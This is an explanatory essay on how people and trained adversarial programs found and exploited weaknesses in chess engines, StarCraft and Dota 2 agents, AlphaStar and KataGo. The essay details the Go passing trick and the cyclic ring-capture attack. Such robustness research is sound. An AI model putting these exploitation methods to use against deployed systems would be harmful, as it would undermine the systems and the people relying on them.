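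Deep Blue then passed up a chance to win pawns and slowly squeezed Kasparov's position until he resigned. Khodarkovsky and Shamkovich, from Kasparov's camp, found this disturbing because the machine had played the first game in the materialistic, tactical way they expected of a computer. They suspected that IBM had changed its evaluation function overnight. IBM said its team used the breaks between games to fix weaknesses the games had revealed. If so, Kasparov's experience of the first game may have misled him in the second. He may have resigned in a drawn position, according to the Chessprogramming wiki's *Kasparov versus Deep Blue 1997*.

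The next three games were draws. Kasparov kept choosing unusual openings, and commentators disagreed about how much they helped. The Spectator (1997) said he had a strategic edge in several games but Deep Blue escaped by calculation. In the fourth game, grandmaster John Nunn thought Deep Blue's early set-up was slightly passive, but *Kasparov vs. Deep Blue* says it had more space and some initiative. Kasparov wrote that the anti-computer approach was not his style, so using it also meant not playing to his strengths.

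In the last game of his 1997 match against Deep Blue, Kasparov's seventh move invited a knight sacrifice that opening manuals recommended for White. The Spectator's columnist pointed out that Kasparov had co-written one of those manuals. According to *Deep Blue versus Kasparov, 1997, Game 6*, Deep Blue's system architect, Feng-hsiung Hsu, suggested that Kasparov invited the sacrifice deliberately. The programs Kasparov knew played so badly after the sacrifice that several had instructions never to make it. Deep Blue had the sacrifice in its opening book, played it and won quickly, taking the match 3½–2½.

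If Hsu is right, Kasparov correctly predicted how commercial programs would behave, but Deep Blue behaved differently. Other explanations are that he mixed up the order of two moves or, according to The Spectator, collapsed psychologically. Kasparov blamed tiredness and his unhappiness with IBM's conduct.

### Kramnik gets the program in advance

Vladimir Kramnik, who took Kasparov's title in 2000, says in ChessBase's *Vladimir Kramnik on Man vs Machine and world championships* that he thought it was a mistake to play an unknown opponent without specific preparation. He played eight games against Deep Fritz, a version of Fritz for multiprocessor computers, in Bahrain in October 2002. ChessBase, the source of much of the reporting on the match, also sells Fritz.

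Kramnik had the program before the match, but accounts of how long he had it differ. Laight (2001), in *BrainsinBahrain website replies to Kasparovchess website questions*, reproduces the organisers' statement that they had sent a copy to his assistant that August and would soon send the final version. The organisers had planned the match for 2001 but postponed it for a year after the attacks of 11 September. Under the new conditions, Kramnik was to have the final version for at least a month. ChessBase's *Searching for Vladimir Kramnik* (2002), published 13 days before the first game, describes him practising against that version on the same computer he would face in the match. Kramnik later said he had "a few days" to see the new program. He therefore had the version he would play for at least a short time, and he could study the ordinary commercial version for much longer.

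Fritz's code stayed fixed during the match. Under the rules announced in 2001, the Fritz team could make only small changes to the opening book between games. They could add up to ten half-moves of analysis and change the weight the program gave to lines already in the book.

In the first game, Deep Fritz won a pawn but could not foresee a blockade that made the pawn useless. ChessBase's *The Berlin Wall Holds. Short Draw in Game 1* (2002) says the team could not fix this flaw during the match. Kramnik won the next two games from simplified positions and drew the fourth to lead 3–1.

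During a two-day break, the Fritz team studied Kramnik's wins, and from then on it chose openings that kept the queens on the board and the position complicated, according to ChessBase. In the fifth game, Kramnik was defending a difficult position when he played a move he had earlier rejected, having forgotten why it lost a piece (ChessBase's *SHOCKER! Iceman Kramnik loses game 5* (2002)). In the sixth, he sacrificed a knight for an attack. A human might have collapsed, but the program was suited to this kind of short-term calculation and defended successfully. ChessBase's *News flash* (2002) reports that he got a typical anti-computer position in the seventh game but ended up having to defend it. The last two games were draws, and the match finished 4–4.

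ChessBase later attributed Kramnik's two wins to anti-computer tactics. But in the interview *Mig talks to Kramnik* (Greengard, 2002), Kramnik said he had tried such tactics in training and they no longer worked, because the program had become much better at building up a position. He decided to play normal chess and found that he could outplay Deep Fritz in certain long, strategic endgames. He put its rating at about 2800 overall, close to his own 2807, but at 3000 in positions that suited it. Knowing the program's weakness therefore helped him only if he could reach the right kind of endgame.

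Deep Fritz's operators learned during the match in Bahrain, although the program itself did not. Its programmer, Frans Morsch, told the Mail & Guardian that the first few games had taught them how to challenge Kramnik. They couldn't fix the program's endgame play, but they could steer it away from the endgames it played badly. Someone who finds a weakness in a program that doesn't change may still lose the chance to exploit it if the operators can choose which situations the program enters.

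Kasparov played a four-game match against X3D Fritz, another version of the program, in November 2003. He lost the second game through a blunder. In the third he locked the pawns, and the program moved its pieces back and forth without a useful plan until he won. The other two games were draws, so the match ended 2–2. A player could still beat a strong program by closing the position, but Kasparov's win only made up for his earlier blunder.

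### How Nakamura got Rybka to open the board

Hikaru Nakamura's win over Rybka, then the top chess engine, is a clear case of a player luring a program into a mistake. Copeland describes the game in *Hikaru Nakamura Crushes Computer In Blitz Chess*. Nakamura and Rybka played it online in 2008, with three minutes each and no extra time per move. Nakamura let Rybka gain space until the pawns blocked each other completely, then gave up both rooks for lesser pieces. This put Rybka about four pawns ahead by the usual count, but rooks need open lines, and the blocked pawns left none.

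As the fifty-move limit approached, Rybka advanced a pawn to avoid the draw. This was a serious error because it opened the position for Nakamura, who broke through and delivered checkmate on move 271.

Copeland doesn't go through Rybka's calculations, but a search program could easily make this choice. While the draw is too far ahead for the search to reach, every waiting move appears to keep the four-pawn lead. Once the search reaches the draw, waiting scores zero, but a pawn move that restarts the count still scores well. The program therefore opens the board even though it would do better to accept the draw. Nakamura could exploit this without knowing Rybka's code, because he only needed to create a position in which he could expect this response.

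Nakamura had also practiced against the engine. Copeland, who warns that his memory is a little shaky, recalls Nakamura and other masters scraping draws by closing the position. By trial and error, they found ways to beat the engine as it kept repeating the same strategic mistakes. Copeland doesn't say how many games they lost along the way. His article presents the win as one of the ten best games of the decade, a selection that would leave out failed attempts, so the game shows that the method could work but not how often it did.

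### Short matches and unequal clocks

The championship matches avoid this problem because every game counts, but they are too short to measure a small advantage. If two equally good players draw half their games and each win a quarter, they will finish a six-game match level only 23 per cent of the time. One of them will win by at least two points, as in a 4–2 result, 39 per cent of the time. Deep Blue's one-point win is therefore weak evidence that it was the better player. Kramnik's 3–1 lead is not conclusive either, since a given player would do at least that well over four games against an equal opponent about one time in seven.

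A short match provides even less evidence about the effect of knowing a program's design. Kramnik did not play a second match against the same program without having studied it, so there is no comparison. The change in results during the Bahrain match is consistent with the explanation about the openings, but Kramnik's blunder in the fifth game also contributed a lot.

In the annual Aegon tournaments in The Hague, people beat the computers 84–60 in 1992 and tied them 114–114 in 1994, but lost 162½–137½ in 1996 and 151½–148½ in 1997. The early tournaments attracted mainly local players and specialists in anti-computer tactics, while masters and grandmasters joined later. The scores therefore reflect both the programs' improvement and a change in the type of opponent.

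Fast games usually favour the program. In 1998 the program Rebel 10 beat Viswanathan Anand, then ranked second in the world, 5–3. It won the four fastest games 3–1 and the next two, with fifteen minutes a side, 1½–½. Anand won the two games at normal tournament speed 1½–½. Nakamura's game is an odd exception, because each side had only three minutes for 271 moves, about two-thirds of a second per move, and Copeland notes that Rybka was in severe time trouble at the end. The blocked position may have hurt the engine more than it hurt Nakamura, who already had a plan.

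### Why anti-computer chess stopped working

David Levy, an international master known for quiet, waiting play against computers, beat the reigning computer champion, Cray Blitz, 4–0 in 1984. Five years later he lost 4–0 to Deep Thought, Deep Blue's predecessor. Deep Thought searched further ahead than Cray Blitz, so its search covered more of his slow plans.

Kramnik's second match against Deep Fritz, in 2006, is a better comparison because he had good access to the program both times. He received a copy more than a month in advance, and during games he could see its opening-book display until it ran out of book moves. He reported finding "a few tiny weaknesses" in a program much stronger than the 2002 version (ChessBase's *Kramnik*). He kept the first five games strategic but lost the second when he overlooked a checkmate in one move. He needed a win in the last game, so he chose a sharper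 opening, and lost again. The program won the match 4–2 (FIDE's *World Chess Champion Vladimir Kramnik vs. Deep Fritz*, 2006).

Faster computers explain only part of the improvement. Deep Fritz searched about three million positions a second in 2002 and at least eight million in 2006. Even with the best possible pruning, each extra half-move of depth multiplies the number of positions to search by about six, so the added speed would have deepened the search by less than one half-move. Programs that skip unpromising lines gain more from extra speed, but this rough calculation suggests that better search methods and evaluation account for much of the improvement. This agrees with Kramnik's remarks in 2002 about the program's positional play.

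Programmers also removed particular weaknesses that human opponents could exploit. They gave programs tables of solved endgames, computed backwards from the final positions. In the 2006 match, these tables covered every position with five or fewer pieces. From 2020, leading engines such as Stockfish replaced handwritten evaluation formulas with small neural networks trained on large numbers of positions. These networks can detect long-term advantages that the old formulas missed. The last known human win against a top program under normal tournament conditions was Ruslan Ponomariov's against Fritz in November 2005.

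Fortresses are a harder weakness to eliminate from chess engines. A fortress is a defensive set-up that the stronger side can't break, however much material it has. If the stronger side can always make another harmless move, the draw under the fifty-move rule may be 100 half-moves away, and a spare pawn move restarts the count. The engine's search may not reach that far, so it can still overrate its position unless its evaluation recognises the pattern. Opponents can make only limited use of this weakness, because a fortress normally saves a draw rather than winning the game, and the defender first has to survive long enough to build it.

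People can still beat engines that start with a handicap. In 2020 the grandmaster David Smerdon beat the engine Komodo 5–1 when it began each game without one of its knights, although most commentators expected Komodo to win. The missing knight makes it impossible to tell how much his knowledge of engines contributed to the win.

### Arimaa and Go

Kasparov's defeat by Deep Blue in 1997 inspired the invention of Arimaa, a game meant to be easy for people and hard for search programs. It uses a chess set, but a player can make up to four small steps in a turn, which gives about 17,000 possible turns in a typical position. Without pruning, a machine as fast as Deep Blue could examine every turn and every reply to it in under two seconds, but it would need almost seven hours to look one turn further. Captures are rare enough that a game can end with most pieces still on the board, so tables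 of solved endgames are little help.

People beat the best Arimaa programs until 2015, when David Wu's program Sharp defeated a team of human players. Wu had used records of expert games to train Sharp to recognize promising moves, so it didn't have to search all 17,000 possible moves in a turn equally. The game's designers had correctly identified a weakness of exhaustive search, but human players lost that advantage once someone found a good way to search selectively.

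Go has far more possible moves than chess, and programmers had no good formula for evaluating its positions. Google DeepMind's Go program, AlphaGo, combined trained neural networks with Monte Carlo tree search. It beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, 4–1 in March 2016. DeepMind had frozen the program before the match, so it could not learn from one game to the next.

AlphaGo had different weaknesses from a classical chess program because it used Monte Carlo search, which estimates a move's value by averaging over sampled continuations. Suppose that 19 of the opponent's 20 replies to a move lose and one wins. An exhaustive search would reject the move because the opponent can choose the winning reply. A Monte Carlo search that samples the replies equally rates the move as 95 per cent successful, and corrects this only after it has examined the winning reply often enough. Precise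 tactical play, which usually failed against chess programs, can therefore work against this type of search.

Lee won the fourth game in this way. He played an unexpected move in the middle of AlphaGo's territory, and AlphaGo misjudged the consequences, made a series of poor moves and never recovered. Lee had found a position that AlphaGo handled badly, but not a way to reach such positions at will, and he lost the fifth game. Researchers later trained a program to search for weaknesses in KataGo, a learned Go program that Wu wrote after Sharp, and found a repeatable method of beating it.

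## People against computer players in real-time video games

In a real-time strategy game, unlike in chess or Go, both sides act at once and each sees only part of the map. StarCraft, a science-fiction war game, hides everything except the area around a player's own units, as Kim, Kim and colleagues explain in *Performance Evaluation Gaps in a Real-Time Strategy Game* (2018). Players gather resources, construct buildings and train armies, and win by destroying the opponent's buildings or forcing a surrender.

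These games also involve far more decisions than chess. Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019), in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, estimate that their agent acted about 20,000 times in a game of Dota 2, another real-time game, choosing each time from 8,000 to 80,000 possible actions. A chess game lasts about 80 moves, with far fewer options at each. Programmers can still use search for limited problems, such as a single battle, but the agents in this section relied mainly on scripts or learning.

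### Scouting and feints

Players have to infer an opponent's plan from the little they can see. Early in a StarCraft game, they usually send a unit to scout the opponent's base, and the opponent tries to kill it or drive it off. They scout mainly to learn the opponent's build order, the sequence in which a player constructs buildings and units. Some build orders prepare for a rush, an attack so early that the other side may not be ready, while others invest in a larger economy first.

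Suppose a program's designers expect one opponent in five to rush, and that two early barracks appear in 90 per cent of rushes and 10 per cent of other openings. If the program's scout sees two barracks, the chance of a rush rises from 20 per cent to 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.08), or about 69 per cent. A program with the rule "build defences if a rush is more likely than not" will now build them. An opponent who knows the rule can let the scout see two barracks, chase it away and then spend everything on the economy, while the program spends resources on defences it doesn't need.

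This feint is like a bluff in poker. A program that ignores its scouts is as hard to lure as the Zombie aircraft, but it also won't be ready for a real rush. Real-time play allows another kind of feint because armies take time to travel. A small threat to one base may pull defenders away from another, and the opponent can repeat the threat as soon as the defenders head back.

### Scripts that players learn by the third game

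Commercial games have often used a fixed script to control computer opponents. A script uses little memory or computing power, and it lets designers guarantee the experience they intended, according to van Lent, Riedl and colleagues (2005), in *Increasing Replayability with Deliberative and Reactive Planning*. Players enjoy working out how to beat the script, but after a fairly small number of games they find a strategy that works and then keep repeating it.

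Van Lent and colleagues give the example of Full Spectrum Command, a training game for company commanders in the US Army and the Singapore Armed Forces. The player plans a mission for 120 light infantry soldiers in three platoons, adjusts the plan during the fighting and then reviews the results. A mission designer scripts the enemy's behavior in each mission. By the third or fourth attempt, players know the script and use it to win, sometimes with choices that would be very poor against any other enemy. The review after each mission speeds this up by showing the player the enemy's plan. Van Lent and colleagues present this as an observation about their trainees and report no experiment that measured it.

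Designers can make a scripted opponent stronger without changing how predictable it is. The most difficult built-in opponents in StarCraft II can see the entire map and gather resources faster than a player can, according to the South China Morning Post's *StarCraft II's best bots crushed by Tencent's AI algorithms*. Full vision should protect them from tricks that depend on hiding things. But of two programs from the Chinese company Tencent that had neither advantage, one won more than 70 per cent of its games against these opponents and the other won more than 90 per cent.

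Van Lent and colleagues proposed replacing the script with a planner. Their system composes a new plan before every mission, whereas dynamic scripting changes how often a program uses each hand-written rule according to past results. The planner works backwards from the enemy's goal, such as keeping a base secure, breaking it into smaller tasks and adding the steps they require. In one plan, the first unit defends a central building, the second patrols the perimeter and the third prepares an ambush. The planner then adds the movements that take each unit to its position. Soar, the production system described earlier, carries out the plan and can interrupt it, for example to return fire.

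The planner could produce nearly 30 different plans for this small example in under five minutes. Many differed only in which unit did what, so a player might still learn to expect a patrol and an ambush somewhere. The planner also favoured plans unlike those it had used before, which makes repetition less likely, but a player who knew this could rule out recent plans. Van Lent and colleagues had run one complete scenario with a limited set of tactical tasks, but had not yet tested whether people found the new opponent harder to predict.

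### StarCraft programs that kept to their plans

Since 2010, researchers and hobbyists have entered programs, usually called bots, in annual StarCraft competitions. *StarCraft AI Competition* (Farooq, Oh and colleagues, 2016) describes a 2015 winner, ZZZKBot (listed there as ZZZBot), a simple script that relied entirely on an early attack, or rush. It collected minerals until it had 200, built the structure that produces cheap attackers called Zerglings, and sent them out before the opponent could prepare. ZZZKBot won 81 per cent of its games against other bots.

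One of the organisers, a former professional StarCraft II player, also played against most of the bots. He easily stopped ZZZKBot's rush, and the bot could not recover. Against the second-placed bot, Tscmoo, he saw buildings that revealed a plan to produce aircraft. Tscmoo kept to that plan anyway, and he countered it and won. The third-placed bot behaved similarly. Farooq and colleagues add that one bot could beat another repeatedly with the same surprise, which would be unlikely to work twice against a person.

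Kim and colleagues ran a larger trial in which 15 novices, 15 intermediates and 15 experts played against 18 leading bots from the competitions of 2011 to 2015. Each person played six games, and people won 237 of the 270. Novices lost 25 of their 90 games, intermediates lost 7 and experts lost 1. Nobody played the same bot twice in the trial, so the experts did not need practice games to learn a particular bot's script.

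The players' comments are better evidence than the win rates that the bots were inflexible, since the win rates could simply mean that the bots were weak. Most experts said that the bots stuck to their original strategy after scouting and did not produce units suited to the opponent's army. The bots also fought on unfavourable ground and gave up important positions to avoid small losses. Kim and colleagues note that the later bots had several strategies and used scouting to choose between them, so they could adapt somewhat within a game, though evidently not enough to trouble experts.

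In the competitions, newer bots generally beat older ones, but a bot's win rate against other bots had almost no correlation (0.05) with how highly people rated its play. However, the bots from 2015 made up only a third of the field but accounted for 45 per cent of the human losses, which suggests that they were somewhat harder for people to beat.

In October 2017, Sejong University in Seoul staged a StarCraft match between four bots and Song Byung-gu, a former world champion. He beat all four in a total of 27 minutes, according to the BBC's *Human trounces AI bots at StarCraft video game*. The bots were the university's MJ bot, newer versions of ZZZKBot and Tscmoo, and Facebook's CherryPi. One bot carried out 19,000 actions a minute, while top human players manage about 600.

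Song beat each bot in one game. The first, against MJ bot, took about 10 minutes, and the others less than six each. He told Lee, in *AI still has long way to go*, that the bots' styles were "structured and stereotyped" and that they made poor decisions in combat. MJ bot followed a script and had already lost most of its practice games against 20 people. Its chief developer said that it could carry out preset tasks but not make decisions during play. An elite player would probably have beaten such weak opponents without noticing any pattern, so the result is weak evidence of how much Song gained from predicting them.

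Song also thought the bots were too cautious. Most bots of the time attacked or retreated depending on the relative size of the two armies, according to VRROOM's *Facebook Loses The StarCraft War For AI Bots*. An opponent who knew this rule could keep a bot away by gathering a large force where the bot could see it, or invite an attack by hiding part of the army.

A more responsive script won a 2018 bot competition. Its developers had written different strategies for different types of opponent, according to MIT Technology Review's *An old-fashioned AI has won a StarCraft shootout*. Dave Churchill, an organiser, said that bots could beat some amateurs but were still nowhere near the level of experts.

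### Odd tactics against OpenAI's first Dota 2 agent

In Dota 2, each player controls one hero. Streams of weaker units called creeps, which the players do not control, march towards the enemy base and attack whatever they meet. The game normally has five players on each side, but OpenAI began with an agent for one-on-one games. OpenAI's *More on Dota 2* (2017) explains that the agent learned mainly by playing against itself. The developers chose the sets of items it could buy and trained its opening manoeuvre separately.

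On 7 August 2017, the agent won eight of its nine games against three current or former professionals. It lost the other to Pajkatt, who bought a magic wand, a healing item, unusually early. He baited the agent into a fight and then healed himself. The agent was generally good at predicting who would win a fight, but it had never trained against an opponent who bought the wand early. OpenAI added this purchase to the agent's training.

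Two days later, the agent beat Arteezy, a top player, 10–0. The next day's version beat Sumail, a leading one-on-one player, 6–0, but Sumail then won 2–1 against the previous day's version. The extra training may explain the difference, or Sumail may have learned from his six losses, but three games are too few to tell.

OpenAI then let visitors to a tournament try to beat the agent by any means they liked. They played more than 1,000 games and found three methods that worked:

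- A player could lure the agent's creeps away as soon as they appeared. With dozens of creeps chasing the player around the map, the agent's tower eventually fell.
- Two cheap items, an orb of venom and a wind lace, made the player's hero much faster than the agent's at the start. This allowed a quick first kill, and the player then needed only one more to win.
- Several highly rated players killed the agent at the very start by landing three to five attacks in quick succession.

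The creep trick is a clear example of a blind spot because it put the agent in a situation unlike those in its training. The early attacks took a lot of skill, so players who used them were more outplaying the agent than tricking it. Other tricks failed, such as trying to distract the agent with couriers, the units that carry items to heroes. OpenAI does not say how many of the 1,000 games people won or how many attempts they needed to discover each method.

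All the improvements OpenAI describes took place between matches, so the developers responded to Pajkatt's tactic, not the agent during play. OpenAI expected to be able to fix the three later exploits in a similar way. Before the match with Arteezy, a new version of the agent was losing a lot of health at the start of each game. This turned out to be a feint it had learned, which baited other copies of the agent into attacking too aggressively. Further training taught the agent to counter it.

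### OpenAI Five against the public

OpenAI's next agent, OpenAI Five, controlled a full team with five copies of one neural network. It supported only 17 of the game's 117 heroes. The network had a memory of the game so far, so it could respond to what its opponents had done. Hand-written scripts still handled some decisions, including the order in which heroes bought items and the courier's movements.

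An earlier version of OpenAI Five lost two games to top players in August 2018, according to OpenAI's *The International 2018* (2018). In April 2019, after much more training, OpenAI Five beat the reigning world champions, OG, 2–0. OpenAI then opened it to the public from 18 to 21 April to find out how far people could exploit it (OpenAI, 2019). According to WIN.gg's *OpenAI bots defeat thousands of human teams in OpenAI Arena*, OpenAI had switched off learning for the trial, so every team faced the same policy.

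Berner and colleagues report that 3,193 teams played 7,257 games against OpenAI Five, and that 29 of those teams won a total of 42 games. The agent's win rate was therefore 99.4 per cent, but this figure counts 3,140 games that people abandoned as wins for the agent. Players often left when they were losing or had drawn an unfavourable set of heroes. People won about 1 per cent of the 4,117 games they finished.

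GamesBeat's *OpenAI's Dota 2 bot defeated 99.4% of players in public matches* reports that the first human win came after 459 games, when Alpha Red, a professional Thai team, beat the bot in a 45-minute game. The average team played about two games, which gave it little chance to learn from its mistakes. Teams with at least one win had won 24 per cent of their games, which works out at about six games played per team. They may have succeeded because they tried more often, because they were better players, or both.

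One team won ten games in a row. The other 28 winning teams shared 32 wins, so at least 24 of them won only once, and most winning teams did not go on to find a reliable way to win.

ONE Esports' *OpenAI's bots trounced humans 7215 to 42 in Dota 2* describes how one team beat OpenAI Five ten times. Its players avoided large fights and attacked along separate lanes. They killed OpenAI Five's creeps before the creeps could reach their base, because buildings are much harder to damage when no enemy creeps are nearby. They used invisibility to escape ambushes and to attack buildings before running away. OpenAI Five was also slow to defend its Ancient, the structure a team must destroy to win, so the players bought items for damaging buildings and destroyed the Ancient quickly once it was exposed.

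This method fits Berner and colleagues' description of the agent's style. OpenAI Five relied heavily on large group battles, and early versions struggled when opponents avoided these battles. By the time of the trial, it could hold back and gather resources if it fell behind, but the ten-win team still kept it from playing the kind of game in which it was strongest.

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief technology officer, said that nobody had found "easy-to-execute exploits" of the kind that affect human-programmed bots. The results support him for ordinary players. Players shared suspected weaknesses on Reddit and Discord throughout the trial, yet the winners in competitive mode had a very high average rating of 6,500. But ten consecutive wins show that a skilled team could repeat a method against the frozen agent. Brockman thought further training could teach the agent to handle invisibility,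 but he called the scripted parts a clear weakness that training would not change.

### MaNa's win over AlphaStar

DeepMind's learned agent AlphaStar won five StarCraft II games against the professional TLO, who was not playing his usual race, and then five against MaNa, a stronger professional who was playing his. AI Impacts' *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans* dates the games to December 2018 and reports that DeepMind kept the results secret until a live broadcast on 24 January 2019. The broadcast came about 15 months after Song predicted that people might start losing within three or four years.

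MaNa played one more game during the broadcast and won. His opponent was a new agent that could see only as much of the map at once as a human player can. The ten earlier agents could view all the visible areas at once, according to *AlphaStar AI goes 10-1 against human pros in demonstration* (2019).

During the live game, MaNa repeatedly harassed AlphaStar's base with units from a flying transport called a warp prism, which drew AlphaStar's army back and forth. One commenter on the article credits his win to this weakness, but another points out that MaNa himself said the transport attack did not win him the match. According to the article, he won through careful scouting and a powerful army of Immortals, which defeated AlphaStar's large force of Stalkers. These accounts are compatible if the harassment delayed AlphaStar's attack while MaNa built his army.

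MaNa beat the new agent in their first game. His five earlier losses may have taught him about AlphaStar's habits, but DeepMind had also changed how the agent saw the map, so the win cannot be credited to his experience alone. Like OpenAI Five, a trained AlphaStar agent could react to events but did not learn during a game. MaNa did not play the new agent again, so he could not test whether the same harassment would work a second time.

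### Training against exploiters

An agent that practises only against copies of itself may never face the strategy that beats it. Suppose an agent always builds Stalkers, and a particular army defeats Stalkers but loses to almost everything else. A copy that is rewarded for winning in general is unlikely to use this army, so the agent never learns to counter it. A human opponent who has watched the agent play can use the army because they only need to beat Stalkers.

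AlphaStar's developers addressed this problem by training it in a league of different agents. OpenAI Five practised against its current and past selves, but AlphaStar's league also contained agents trained to beat particular groups of opponents, as Berner and colleagues note. Some of these, called exploiters, were trained to find weaknesses in the main agents or in the league as a whole, so they did not have to play well against everyone. In the Stalker example, an exploiter would be rewarded for discovering the unusual army. A frozen copy would then join the league, and the main agent would keep losing practice games to that copy until it learned to counter the army.

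An exploiter is an adversarial policy that developers train against one main agent to find its weaknesses before opponents do. It can play far more games than a person could, but it finds only the weaknesses that its training reaches, so a person may still think of a plan that no exploiter has tried.

By October 2019, AlphaStar could play all three StarCraft II races under stricter limits on its view and rate of action, according to DeepMind (2019). PC Gamer's *DeepMind's AlphaStar AI is now a full-blown StarCraft 2 Grandmaster* reports that it reached Grandmaster level with each race in online games against people and rated above 99.8 per cent of officially ranked players. The exploiters may have helped, but DeepMind had also changed other parts of the system since MaNa's win, so the rating does not isolate the exploiters' effect.

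As with the poker programs, good results against many opponents can hide a weakness that someone could exploit repeatedly. If one opponent in 200 knew a way to win every time, AlphaStar's overall win rate would fall by at most half a percentage point.

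## Experiments that search for weaknesses in Go programs

Human players had only a few games, or at most a few days, to find weaknesses in AlphaStar and OpenAI Five, but a computer can play a million games against an opponent that does not change. Researchers have trained adversarial policies this way, each to beat one agent. AlphaStar's developers trained exploiters in a similar way, but in the Go experiments outsiders attacked a program that was already finished and in wide use.

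### Robots that lost to flailing opponents

The method came from work on simulated robots. In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) trained new opponents against frozen copies of humanoid robots that had learned two-player contests by self-play. The new opponents won reliably, although their movements looked random and uncoordinated. Observing them produced very different activity in the robots' neural networks than observing a normal opponent did.

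The attacks worked better when the robots received more detailed observations. But *Observed Adversaries in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) found that learned policies were still vulnerable when they received only a few numbers describing the whole situation, so the fault may not lie only in perception. Gleave and colleagues could protect a robot against one adversary by training it further, but repeating the attack produced another adversary that beat it.

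These robots performed worse than people would, so they may have lost simply because they weren't very good. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) tested this explanation by attacking KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program at the time.

### How the attacker trained against KataGo

KataGo combines a learned neural network with search. For a given position, the network assigns a probability to each possible next move and estimates the chance of winning. Monte Carlo tree search then uses these outputs to explore continuations. Researchers measure the amount of search in visits, each of which adds roughly one position to the search. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo plays better than any human above about 128 visits per move. KataGo's policy stayed fixed throughout the experiments.

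The attacker could submit any position to KataGo's network and read the output, but could not see the numbers inside the network. In a game, it could only place stones or pass, like any other player. Anyone who can run a copy of a program has at least this much access.

The adversary started as a randomly initialised network, much smaller than KataGo's. It played against frozen copies of KataGo and learned only from its own moves, so that it would learn to beat KataGo rather than imitate it. When it searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies.

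An adversary that loses every game learns little, so the researchers first trained it against an early, weak version of KataGo. They moved it to a stronger version whenever it won more than half its games. Once it reached the strongest version, they gradually increased KataGo's search to 131,072 visits per move, requiring a win rate of 75 per cent before each increase.

### A trick with passing, and a rule to stop it

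The first adversary that Wang and colleagues trained won by getting KataGo to end the game too early. A game of Go ends when both players pass one after the other, and the player who controls more of the board wins. People usually agree at the end which stones are beyond saving and remove them before counting. The computer rules used in these experiments omit this step, so a player gets no points for an area that still contains enemy stones. The adversary secured one corner and scattered stones elsewhere. KataGo passed without capturing them, and the adversary then passed too and won on points.

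This worked in 99.9 per cent of games against KataGo without search, which plays at about the level of a weak professional. In a sample of 250 games, KataGo's network predicted after its last move that it would win by an average of 134.5 points, but it lost by about 86 points one move later. KataGo had trained under these rules, and the researchers had switched off its optional settings for playing like a human.

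Even a little search protected KataGo, but at low search levels the adversary could win many more games by predicting KataGo's moves accurately. When KataGo used 8 visits per move, the adversary won 15 per cent of games if it predicted the moves from KataGo's network alone, and 88 per cent if it also simulated KataGo's search. When KataGo used 16 visits, the adversary won only 8 per cent of games even if it simulated the search.

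The researchers then wrote a rule that forbade KataGo to pass while it had any legal move outside its own secure territory. The adversary lost all 1,000 games against this version. But the rule created a new weakness. Go has standoffs in which whoever moves first loses their stones, and the rule forced KataGo to move in one if it was the only place left to play. Another adversary learned to set up these standoffs and beat the version with the rule, but lost to the version without the rule.

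### How the cyclic attack works

Training against the version with the passing rule also produced the cyclic adversary, which became the main result. Its method depends on Go's capture rules. Players take turns placing stones on the intersections of a grid, and neighbouring stones of the same colour form a group. The empty points next to a group are its liberties. A player who fills a group's last liberty captures the group and removes it from the board.

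In this attack, the adversary first places a small group that looks lost, and KataGo surrounds the group with stones that join up into a ring. The adversary then slowly surrounds the ring from the outside. Finally, it fills the ring's remaining liberties and captures it. The ring is usually so large that its loss decides the game.

In one game that Wang and colleagues analyse, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at above 90 per cent before move 10, because the adversary's opening was so poor. The adversary placed its bait on move 20 and began to surround the ring on move 74. KataGo could have saved the ring until move 189 with moves that a player with a few months' experience might find. In games like this, KataGo usually estimates its chance of winning at above 99 per cent until shortly before the capture, often until one move before.

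The cyclic adversary won 97.3 per cent of 1,000 games against the ordinary version of KataGo, without the passing rule, when KataGo used 4,096 visits per move. It still won 72 per cent of 50 games when KataGo used 10 million visits, which would take more than an hour per move on a powerful home computer. The adversary used only 600 visits.

Wang and colleagues measured training compute in days of work by one V100 graphics processor (GPU-days). Training the adversary took about 2,223 GPU-days, or 14 per cent of their estimate for KataGo. An earlier version, trained with 7.6 per cent of that estimate, won 94 per cent of its games against KataGo at 4,096 visits with the passing rule. The 14 per cent figure is probably too high, because they deliberately used a low estimate for KataGo's training. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) puts the share at 10 per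 cent.

The adversary lost to a novice on the research team, and a public Go server ranked it as a beginner after more than 2,300 games. A much weaker version from early in KataGo's training resisted the attack better than later versions. Wang and colleagues think this version often made unnecessary defensive moves, as human beginners do, and that these sometimes saved its ring by accident.

Odd play alone was not enough to beat KataGo. The researchers wrote simple scripts that played at random, kept to the edge of the board, moved in a spiral or mirrored the opponent's moves. One script won 45 per cent of its games as White against KataGo without search, but none worked well once KataGo searched with at least four visits. The cyclic attack succeeded because it led to a specific kind of position that KataGo judged badly.

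### Why KataGo misjudges rings

David Wu, KataGo's creator, suggests that the network counts a ring's liberties more than once. Information about a group seems to pass through the network from stone to neighbouring stone. This process stops at the ends of a line of stones, but in a ring it can go round again without the network detecting that it has returned to its starting point. A ring with six liberties might then appear to have twelve or more, and so look safe.

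Wang and colleagues tested whether the ring shape itself mattered by comparing pairs of positions that differed by a stone or two. The difference broke the ring but barely affected the score, the best move or which groups were safe. KataGo still evaluated the two positions very differently. A few parts of the network's 26th layer responded strongly to the change, and later training against the attack altered the same parts. This is good evidence that rings cause the network to misjudge positions, but it does not show that double counting is the reason.

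Wu had also suggested that the network's convolutional design might be the cause, because each step in such a network combines information only from nearby points. Tseng and colleagues tested this by training a Go program with a vision transformer, a type of network that can relate distant parts of the board directly. The program won two of three games against professionals. At 65,536 visits per move, it lost 78 per cent of its games against a version of the cyclic adversary that the researchers had trained further to beat it. Even the original adversary, which had not been trained against the transformer, won 2.5 per cent of games when the transformer used 512 visits.

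Convolution therefore can't be the whole explanation. Tseng and colleagues think self-play is a more likely cause, since rings in danger of capture may rarely arise when a program plays copies of itself. The network could then learn a way of judging groups that works in almost all of its games but fails on rings.

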